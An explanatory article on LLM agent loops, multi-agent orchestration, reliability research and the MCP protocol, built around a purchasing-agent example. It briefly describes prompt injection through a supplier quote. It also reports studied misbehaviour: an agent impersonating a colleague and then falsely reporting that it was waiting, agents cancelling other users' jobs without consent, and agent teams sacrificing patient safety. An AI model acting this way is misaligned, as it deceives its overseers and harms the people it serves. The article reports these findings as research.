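# LLM agent frameworks and the MCP and A2A communication standards

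## How a language model becomes an agent that uses tools

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program, called an agent framework, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching a database or sending an email, and returns the results to the model. It also stores the state of the run and connects the model to people and other agents. Much of the communication to and from agents now uses two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects independent agents to each other.

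### The loop

A language model on its own cannot check a company's stock, so if someone asks it how many laptop chargers the company has, it can only give a plausible answer. To get the actual number, it can make a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and the values to pass to it in a format that a program recognises. The program can then run the function. The model never executes anything itself, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, leaves execution to the developer's application.

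Take a purchasing agent. An office manager tells it to reorder 40 laptop chargers for at most $2,000. The developer has given it three tools: `check_stock` looks up the company's inventory, `get_quote` asks a supplier for a price, and `pay_supplier` sends money. Here is a definition of `get_quote` in the format OpenAI's interface accepts:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_quote",
  "description": "Ask a supplier for a price. Does not place an order.",
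  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier": {"type": "string", "description": "Supplier ID, e.g. SUP-014"},
      "item": {"type": "string", "description": "Catalogue number"},
      "quantity": {"type": "integer", "description": "Number of units"}
    },
    "required": ["supplier", "item", "quantity"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

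The part under `parameters` is a JSON Schema, a common notation for the fields a piece of data must have and the type of each. A call to the tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_02",
  "name": "get_quote",
  "arguments": "{\"supplier\":\"SUP-014\",\"item\":\"CHG-65W\",\"quantity\":40}"
}
```

Around calls of this kind the framework runs the following loop.

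1. It assembles the context, meaning all the text the model gets at this step: the developer's instructions, the manager's request, the tool definitions, and every call and result so far.
2. It sends the context to the model and receives the output.
3. It parses the output, which may contain no tool call, one, or several.
4. It checks the arguments of each call against the tool's schema. If they don't fit, the model gets an error message instead of a result.
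5. It executes the call by running ordinary code, in this case a request to the supplier's server.
6. It appends the result to the context, labelled with the call's ID so that the model can match results to requests.
7. It goes back to the beginning, unless the run has reached a stopping condition.

A run usually stops when the model produces an output with no tool call, which the framework treats as the final answer. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run can also stop if it reaches its turn limit or a tool fails, or it can pause until a person approves an action.

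In the simplest version of the purchase, the model calls `check_stock`, which returns 3. It then calls `get_quote`, and the supplier's server returns quote Q-118 for $46 a charger, $1,840 in total. It calls `pay_supplier`, receives a confirmation, and writes a message to the manager. The whole run takes four calls to the model. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the history of the run, whether the application resends it or the provider stores it. Tool definitions also take up context, and OpenAI bills for them as input. OpenAI suggests in its guide offering fewer than about 20 tools at the start of a turn and letting the model search for the rest.

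The schema check does not catch arguments that have the right type but the wrong value. OpenAI's strict mode ensures that arguments fit the schema, so it rules out a quantity of "forty" where the schema requires an integer. It still allows 400 when the manager wanted 40, because both are integers. Researchers therefore count several kinds of error separately. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes choosing the right tool, giving it correct arguments, getting the call to execute, and recovering when it fails.

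Better tool design prevents some of these errors. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in values that their code already has. For the purchase, that means `pay_supplier` should accept only a quote number. The code behind it should look up the price and the supplier's bank account, so that the model doesn't have to supply the amount, and reject anything over $2,000. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide, describes how the company's coding agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of its starting folder. The mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths. They report spending more time on the tools than on the main prompt.

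Tool results and the user's instructions are both text in the same context, so the model can follow text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. This is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier's quote might include a line asking for payment to a different account.

### Workflows and agents

A programmer could handle the purchase without an agent by writing a script that checks the stock, asks for a quote, and pays if the total is $2,000 or less. The script might call a model once, say to pull the price out of an emailed quote. Anthropic's guide calls this a workflow, meaning that code fixes the path through the models and tools. It defines an agent as a system in which the model directs the process and picks the tools. The distinction is useful because people use "agent" loosely. In *Building effective agents*, a blog note recommending the guide, Willison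 complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition.

The two designs behave differently when something unplanned happens. Suppose the supplier sells chargers only in boxes of 25. The script stops because it has no branch for that case. An agent might try another supplier, ask the manager, or buy two boxes, since 50 chargers at a bulk price could still cost less than $2,000. Any of these could be sensible, and the developer cannot know in advance which one the agent will choose.

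The script also enforces the budget with a line of code that runs every time. In an agent, the budget is a sentence in the context, which the model will probably follow. Code enforces it only if the developer has also built the limit into the payment tool. Much of what agent frameworks provide is code for enforcing such limits.

Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, which may be a single model call. It suggests workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for problems whose steps can't be listed in advance. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

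### Why long runs are fragile

Suppose each step of a run has a 95% chance of success, independent of the other steps, and a single failure ruins the run. The purchase, with its three tool calls, then succeeds 86% of the time (0.95³), and a run of twenty steps succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The same formula makes small gains in reliability look very valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that, with a per-step reliability of p, success drops to a chosen rate s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 95% reliability per step, a run's chance of success falls below 50% at 14 steps. At 99% it does so at 69 steps, and at 99.9% at 693. The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

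The 36% figure is based on the assumptions that steps are independent and that agents never recover from a mistake. Both assumptions are false, and how they are wrong matters more in practice than the figure itself.

A model's errors are not always independent, because earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as words came in, one per turn. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but without step-by-step reasoning even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and making the models larger did not fix this.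 Models trained to reason before answering were mostly unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Agents on more realistic tasks show a similar pattern. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared consecutive tool calls within the same run and found that when one call was off the standard path for the task, the chance that the next call would also be off it rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

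Errors that cause further errors make the 64% of runs that contain a mistake harder to rescue, but they don't lower the 36% chance that all 20 steps succeed, because a flawless run has no first error to set off others. For a given average reliability, clustered errors can even raise the chance of a flawless run. If one run in twenty fails at every step and the other nineteen are flawless, the average step still succeeds 95% of the time, and so do 95% of the runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that dependence between steps can push the chance of a flawless run well above or well below what the simple formula gives.

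The effect of an early mistake on later calls is also hard to measure. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on chains of dependent tool calls. On chains of six, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 57% of calls right when the researchers supplied a correct history and 18% when it worked from its own. The second figure could not reflect any recovery, because the scoring compared each call with one fixed answer, and after a wrong turn the model no longer had the information to reach that answer. When the researchers instead checked whether each call followed correctly from the value the model held, earlier mistakes cut accuracy by about 15% for this model and 32% for another. Both estimates have wide uncertainty and come from weak models. A stronger model in the same test, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298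 steps.

The other assumption, that runs never recover from errors, matters more. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% have not failed. The per-step error rate is the same in both cases, so an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can tolerate quite a few of them.

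The same researchers had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This suggests that missing information is often not the reason agents fail. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch mistakes and go on to succeed.

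In one run that the paper describes, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Recovery also depends on what the step did. If the purchasing agent asks for a quote on 4 chargers instead of 40, it can safely ask again. But if it sends a payment and the confirmation never arrives, trying again pays the supplier twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which naive retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. A standard defence is an idempotency key, a unique number on each request that lets the receiver ignore repeats. In another benchmark they cite, adding a key to every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

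Newer tests measure recovery from errors directly. *SecondChance* (2026) restores the situation just after an error that an agent made in its own run, then scores separately whether an agent repairs the damage, leaves everything else alone, tells the user and finishes the task. For example, an agent that silently fixes a wrong order gets credit for the repair but not for telling the user.

Data on whole tasks also complicate the formula. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured how success rates fall as tasks get longer, measuring length by the time a human needs. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) found that a constant failure rate per minute of human work fitted the results reasonably well. This is the continuous version of raising 0.95 to the 20th power. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed that model, has since abandoned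 it. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that the failure rate of every model tested falls as the task proceeds. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones. One possible reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, so the runs that get past the early stages are disproportionately on easy tasks. Two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task can be if it has to succeed 99% of the time. This uncertainty matters for uses such as payments, which need high reliability.

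In some kinds of work, task length is not the main reason agents fail. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell from 0.74 to 0.71.

The figure of 95% per step is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of how current models perform. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), describes abilities that are rising fast and getting harder to measure. In the same month, the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, not even the two at the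 top of Epoch's capability index, met its standard for an employee.

### From ReAct to the frameworks of 2026

The loop took its present form in October 2022 with *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a Google model to alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. For factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish with an answer. In a text-based household game, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained on thousands of examples. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed the gains to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problems, not to the interleaving of thought and action. Even so, Noorain and colleagues note that most frameworks still follow the loop. Early frameworks such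 as LangChain (2022) and Auto-GPT (2023) had to extract the action from free text, which failed whenever the model varied its wording. In June 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling. Developers could describe functions in JSON Schema, and the model would return a JSON object with the arguments, according to the launch text in Kanaries' *OpenAI Function Calling*. Strict schemas followed in 2024, and OpenAI released its own framework, the Agents SDK, in March 2025.

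By late 2026, agent frameworks all provide much the same loop. They differ in who runs it, where the state of a run is stored, and how many of the steps the developer fixes in advance. OpenAI alone offers three arrangements, and the ones that require less work from the developer also give less control over what happens between steps. With the Responses API, developers call the model and can write the loop themselves. The Agents SDK is a library that runs the loop inside the developer's application, while the developer's server keeps control of the tools, the stored state and the approval decisions. With the Agents API, OpenAI runs the loop on its own machines, using the software behind its coding agent Codex, and saves the progress of each session.

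Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK packages the loop from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with its tools for reading files and running commands. In LangGraph, from the makers of LangChain, the developer defines a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges are the permitted moves between them. LangGraph is therefore the closest of these frameworks to a workflow, although a node can contain an agent that chooses its own steps. Google's Agent Development Kit combines such agents with ready-made sequences and loops. Microsoft's Agent Framework, the successor to the company's AutoGen and Semantic Kernel projects, also offers both agents and graph-based workflows. Most of these frameworks can also divide work among several agents and save a run so that it can resume later.

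Developers can reasonably use none of these frameworks. Anthropic argued in a 2024 guide that frameworks add layers that hide the prompts and responses, which makes debugging harder, and that wrong assumptions about the underlying code were a common source of customers' errors. It advised developers to start by calling a model directly. That is good advice for the three-tool purchasing agent, whose loop fits in a few dozen lines. It is less persuasive when a run has to wait two days for a signature or leave a record that an auditor can read. Builders seem to have noticed these needs. tegridydev (2026), in *AI Agents List [2026]*, a community directory, includes tools for testing, tracing and permissions under the heading of useful boring stuff.

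### The integration problem

Someone still has to write the code that connects `check_stock` to the stock system, and that code follows the conventions of one framework. If the company's customer-service assistant also needs to look up stock but runs on different software, someone has to write the code again.

Connecting each of N applications to each of M tools takes N×M connectors, so a company with 5 agent applications and 30 internal systems would need 150. If all of them follow one standard, each application and each system implements it once, for a total of N+M, or 35. The saving depends on scale. A single application with 30 tools needs 30 connectors without a standard and 31 implementations with one, so the first adopter gains nothing until others join. These counts exclude work that no standard removes, such as deciding who may log in to each system and describing each tool well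 enough for a model to use it correctly.

MCP addresses this problem for tools and data, but the problem also arises when people and other programs need to reach the agent. Smith (2026) explains in *One Agent, Every Channel* that an agent built for a website's chat window usually needs a new integration layer before it can answer on Telegram or take requests from another agent. The article covers Microsoft's attempt to provide one shared layer for all of these. The number of possible connections grows faster between agents, because any agent may need to reach any other. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and without a common protocol such as A2A, each cooperating pair needs its own integration.

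## How an agent hands subtasks to other agents

An agent passes work to another agent by making a tool call, in the same format it uses for any other tool. The framework can then run the second agent and return its answer to the first, or let the second agent take over the conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to decide first which agent is responsible for replying to the user. Developers can also set the order of the agents in code, run several at once, or put them in a group chat.

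### A subagent called as a tool

Suppose the purchasing agent has to compare six suppliers instead of asking one. The developer could give it a tool called `find_quote`. Behind this tool is a second agent with its own instructions and a single tool, `get_quote`. The purchasing agent is then the orchestrator, and the second agent is its subagent. The call looks like any other:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
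  "call_id": "call_02",
  "name": "find_quote",
  "arguments": "{\"task\":\"Get quotes for 40 units of CHG-65W from all six approved suppliers. Return the quote number and total of the cheapest.\"}"
}
```

The framework starts a new loop for the subagent. The subagent's context contains its instructions, the definition of `get_quote` and the text under `task`, but not the manager's messages. The subagent collects six replies and writes a final answer, "Q-118 from SUP-014, $1,840." The framework returns this answer to the purchasing agent as the result of `call_02`. The purchasing agent, which has kept control throughout, then makes the payment.

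Keeping the two contexts separate, which developers call context isolation, saves space. If each supplier's reply is 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), a single agent would send the model an extra 18,000 tokens at each later step, or 180,000 over ten steps. With a subagent, its answer adds only a few dozen tokens to each step. The saving disappears if the purchase is nearly finished, because the subagent also has to read the replies and needs its own instructions.

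A short context may also make a model more accurate. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a second agent review Devin's code. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe, and that it works best when it starts without any of the coder's context. Yan argues that this is because models miss details when they have a long history to read, and because a reviewer without the user's instructions is freer to question them. These are the company's own figures, and Yan gives none for a reviewer that shares the coder's context.

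Isolation also causes the typical failure of this design, which is that information gets lost between agents. Suppose SUP-014's reply mentions a $200 delivery charge and the subagent leaves it out of its answer. With the charge, the order costs $2,040, which is over the manager's limit, but nothing in the purchasing agent's context shows this. Information can also get lost on the way to the subagent. If the manager needs the chargers by Friday and the purchasing agent doesn't mention this in `task`, the subagent may choose a supplier that takes two weeks.

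### A handoff

Now suppose the company requires a compliance review for any purchase over $1,500. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) uses a similar scenario, in which a procurement agent hands large requests to a compliance agent that another team maintains.

After receiving the $1,840 quote, the purchasing agent calls a tool named `transfer_to_compliance_agent`. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the framework presents every handoff to the model as a tool, with a name of this form by default. The framework then switches agents within the same loop instead of starting a second loop and waiting for an answer, so the next call to the model uses the compliance agent's instructions and tools. The compliance agent asks the manager which department is paying for the chargers, and the manager answers it directly, with nothing going back to the purchasing agent.

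If only the purchasing agent has `pay_supplier` and the developer hasn't defined a transfer back from the compliance agent, the run ends with the order for chargers approved but unpaid. Giving the compliance agent the payment tool would solve this, but would also let the reviewer spend money. A subagent call works better because the purchasing agent can request a ruling, receive "approved" and pay. A handoff makes more sense if the compliance agent needs to ask the manager many questions, since a subagent would have to send each one through the purchasing agent.

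By default, the agent that takes over reads the entire conversation so far. This avoids losing information in a summary, but it also fills the new agent's context with material from another agent's task. Developers can filter the history, and OpenAI supplies a filter that removes all tool calls. In the purchase example, that filter would also remove the supplier's quote, leaving the compliance agent with only the purchasing agent's description of it. If two agents' instructions send the case to each other, they can pass it back and forth until the run reaches its turn limit.

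The names of these operations vary between frameworks. In Docker's *Handoff Tool*, `transfer_task` calls a subagent and collects its result, while `handoff` moves the session to the other agent. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, can filter both what a handoff passes to the receiving agent and what comes back. The institute's *Multi Agent* describes a filter that adds only the receiving agent's last message to the shared conversation. Developers therefore need to check what a framework passes to the receiving agent and what it returns.

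### Graphs, parallel workers and group chats

In a fixed graph, such as one built in LangGraph, the developer's code decides which agent runs next. For the purchase, the code might get a quote, send it to the compliance agent if the total exceeds $1,500, and then pay. Every purchase above that amount is then reviewed, whereas in the handoff version the review happens only if the model calls the compliance agent. Each agent receives the data the developer chose to pass along, and its output goes into a stored state that later steps can read. A graph can fail in situations the developer didn't foresee. If the state has no field for a quote's expiry date, a two-day review can end in a payment on an expired quote, even though the first agent read the date.

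An orchestrator can also start several subagents at once and combine their answers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans a search, saves the plan outside its context in case the context overflows, and starts three to five subagents in parallel. The subagents return their findings, and the lead agent then decides whether it needs more. For complex questions, running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90%.

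In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave instructions that were too short. When it told subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The engineers fixed this by having the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. They also wrote effort limits into the prompt, because early agents had started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. When Anthropic published its account, the lead agent still waited for the whole batch of subagents to finish, so it couldn't redirect one that had gone wrong, and one slow search could delay everything.

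In a group chat, the agents post to a channel that all of them read. A coordinator or a rule may decide who speaks next, but control is often loose, and the result is whatever the agents leave in the chat or in shared files. The amount of reading grows quickly as agents are added. If nine agents each post one message, they have to read 72 messages in total (9×8), and eighteen agents have to read 306. Posting a message to the channel also doesn't determine which agent should act on it. Yan calls loosely organised agent networks mostly a distraction and prefers a manager that divides the work and combines the results.

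### When splitting the work pays

In Anthropic's research system, a lead Claude Opus 4 agent gives searches to Claude Sonnet 4 subagents. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, it found them by dividing the search among subagents, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

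Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain therefore probably came from using more tokens, and a single agent using the same number might have achieved part of it.

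Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of design from the effect of effort. They ran 260 combinations of model, task set and design, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same prompts and tools for every design. The table gives the average score of a single agent and the relative change for two of the four team designs: one where an orchestrator directs subagents, and one where agents work separately and the system merges their answers without checking them.

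| Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 0.318 | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 0.629 | −1% | −11% |
| Software fixes | 0.522 | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50% | −70% |

The average change over all tasks and team designs was −0.3%, but individual results included gains of 81% and losses of 70%. The best explanation for this variation is whether the parts of a task depend on each other. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to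 another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was needed.

On the browsing tasks, orchestrated teams gained nothing, and the best design, in which agents debated as equals, gained 9%. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 90.2% gain. The tasks and models differed, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but it fits the suspicion that much of that gain came from additional tokens. Even this comparison didn't fully equalize effort. It matched the maximum number of iterations, but Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that orchestrated teams took an average of 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and orchestrated teams 4.4-fold, but those figures are estimates of wasted work. The teams' rate of failed tasks was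 only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the mean. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45% success. The direction makes sense because a good single agent leaves less room for improvement. The exact threshold is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The table also contains a counterexample. Single agents scored almost the same on financial analysis and command-line tasks, both well below 45%, but an orchestrator raised the financial analysis score by 81% and lowered the command-line score by 19%.

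Yang and Shi tested the rule in customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and has to follow a written policy. Their multi-agent team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that alone could call tools, and a policy adviser. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and domain, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45% and the rule predicts a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. The team was limited to about four times the tokens a single agent typically used. Without that limit, it matched the single agent at best, using 5.5 times the single agent's median number of tokens.

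In Yang and Shi's experiment, context isolation also did measurable harm. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool definitions, which only the database agent had. Of its orders to change the database, 13% named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. In a small trial where the orchestrator could see the definitions, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly as written, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the full experiment. The losses are therefore stronger evidence against this particular team of agents than against customer service teams in general. Yang and Shi also cite a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela, in which a single agent did best or tied for best at every fixed thinking budget except the smallest.

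Work that produces something is also hard to split up because, as Yan (2025) argues in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, actions involve decisions nobody wrote down, and parallel agents make conflicting ones. Yan imagines two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other builds a bird that doesn't match it. Copying the original request to both doesn't fix this, because neither can see the other's choices about style. Yan recommended using a single agent, with a second model to compress its history on very long tasks, and noted that Claude Code at the time used subagents to answer questions but not to write code.

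By April 2026 Cognition was running teams of agents itself, and Yan had narrowed the objection to letting more than one agent make changes. Extra agents could still search, review and advise. Cognition also had a manager agent that divided large projects among several copies of Devin, which took more work than the company expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't read and acted as if the other agents had the same context, and agents didn't pass on discoveries that affected the others.

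In the purchase, six subagents can safely ask six suppliers for prices at the same time because they are only reading. If two of them can also pay, which is a write, each may buy 40 chargers within its own $2,000 limit, leaving the company with 80. Parallel quotes are worthwhile only if the replies are long or slow to arrive. For an ordinary order, one agent that calls `get_quote` six times is cheaper and has less to keep track of. OpenAI also recommends starting with one agent and adding specialists when part of the job needs different tools, instructions or policies.

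### How teams fail

Researchers first studied team failures by classifying them. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 failure modes in three groups. Kim and colleagues describe the groups as errors of specification, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. The lost delivery charge would fit the second group, and a payment that no agent checked against the budget would fit the third. They also report that raters using MAST's categories agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a classification can't show whether a single agent would have avoided the failures. Later experiments run the same model alone and in a team, then change the team to see what closes the gap in performance.

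Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, did this with five Claude models. In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and the instructions describe a missed case as fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which alone cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 budget for all 100 patients.

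A single agent and a team of one project manager and eight coders therefore both had to choose between the goals. The teams usually gave up more safety than the single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model on its own, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave on another task.

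Because the goals conflicted, the teams that missed more patients also spent less money. The study treats this as a failure because the same model, when given the whole task, usually chose to catch more cases.

Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else, seems to explain much of the safety gap between single agents and teams. The manager gave each coder one module, so a coder could finish its module properly without running the whole program. A coder that noticed missed patients could treat them as outside its assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours.

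This is suggestive, but runs in which an agent attempts a fix may also differ in other ways. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The experiments with remedies are more convincing because the researchers changed the teams directly.

The researchers tried a group chat, reviews of each coder's work, reviews that focused on safety, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but none of these worked reliably. The most effective changes were making one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the average team's score by 26 points, the specification alone by 15, and the two together by 32. The specification hardly changed how often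 agents tested the program or found problems. The researchers infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own modules, which would explain why scores were higher with both than with the lead alone.

Even with the combination, Opus 4.6 was eight points below the single agent on the recommender. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical requests, and an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on Opus 4.1. The study only tested models from one company, so it is unclear whether a safety lead would help teams of other models as much.

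### Agents that serve different people

A developer who controls the whole team can give it a safety lead, but agents often work for different people while sharing a calendar or budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this situation in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, with up to five models in each. It compared a single coordinator agent serving every user with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. The teams did worse overall in all four settings, for different reasons.

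In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Larger teams tended to stall. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents were less passive and cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a team can score well while doing things that users would object to.

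Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams improved results at every team size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator. A related test, in which programmers' agents competed to merge code before a deadline, suggests that the lead mattered because it supplied priorities. In that test, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one.

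Agents given better information may still divide work poorly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services with limited capacity, without seeing each other's choices. They could complete eight jobs with the right split. After they all learned that one service was usable, every agent could reasonably choose it. When all nine did, they completed fewer jobs than the 7.29 expected if each had picked that service at random with 81% probability.

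The third setting in *Worse Together* was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. For 80% of the patients the team missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. For 57%, the agent handling the booking had them when it took its last action but still didn't make the appointment in time. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their failed runs.

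In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages between agents (81%) than with them (70%) in the runs available for comparison, although the agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes. Clearer instructions raised the teams' score from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The researchers told agents to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator might also have improved with those instructions, so this doesn't show that a team is the better design for a clinic.

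In the last setting, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams. The agents sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The framework delivered messages between turns, and the agent often checked out before the request arrived.

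Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed team runs. With no changes, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 46% of reruns. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference (47%), presumably because the lead could also order before reading its messages. The researchers also tried adding a check to the MCP server, the program that gave the agents their ordering tools. The check blocked checkout until the agent had read all its waiting messages, and 73% of reruns succeeded.

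## MCP: connecting an agent to tools and data

The check on unread messages could cover every agent at once because they all placed their orders through the same MCP server, a program that offers tools and data in a standard format. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, and the specification of 28 July 2026 is its fifth version.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Suppose the company writes an MCP server for its stock system. The application the office manager uses is the host, which runs the agent's loop and calls the model. For each server, the host creates a client, a connector that communicates only with that server. If the purchasing agent also gets quotes from a supplier's server and pays through a bank's server, the host has three clients.

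In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent and security policies and keeps the full conversation history. Servers should receive only the information they need and should not be able to see into one another. For example, the stock server gets a catalogue number but not the manager's budget. However, results from all three servers go into the same model context, so the model can copy something from the stock system into a message to the supplier.

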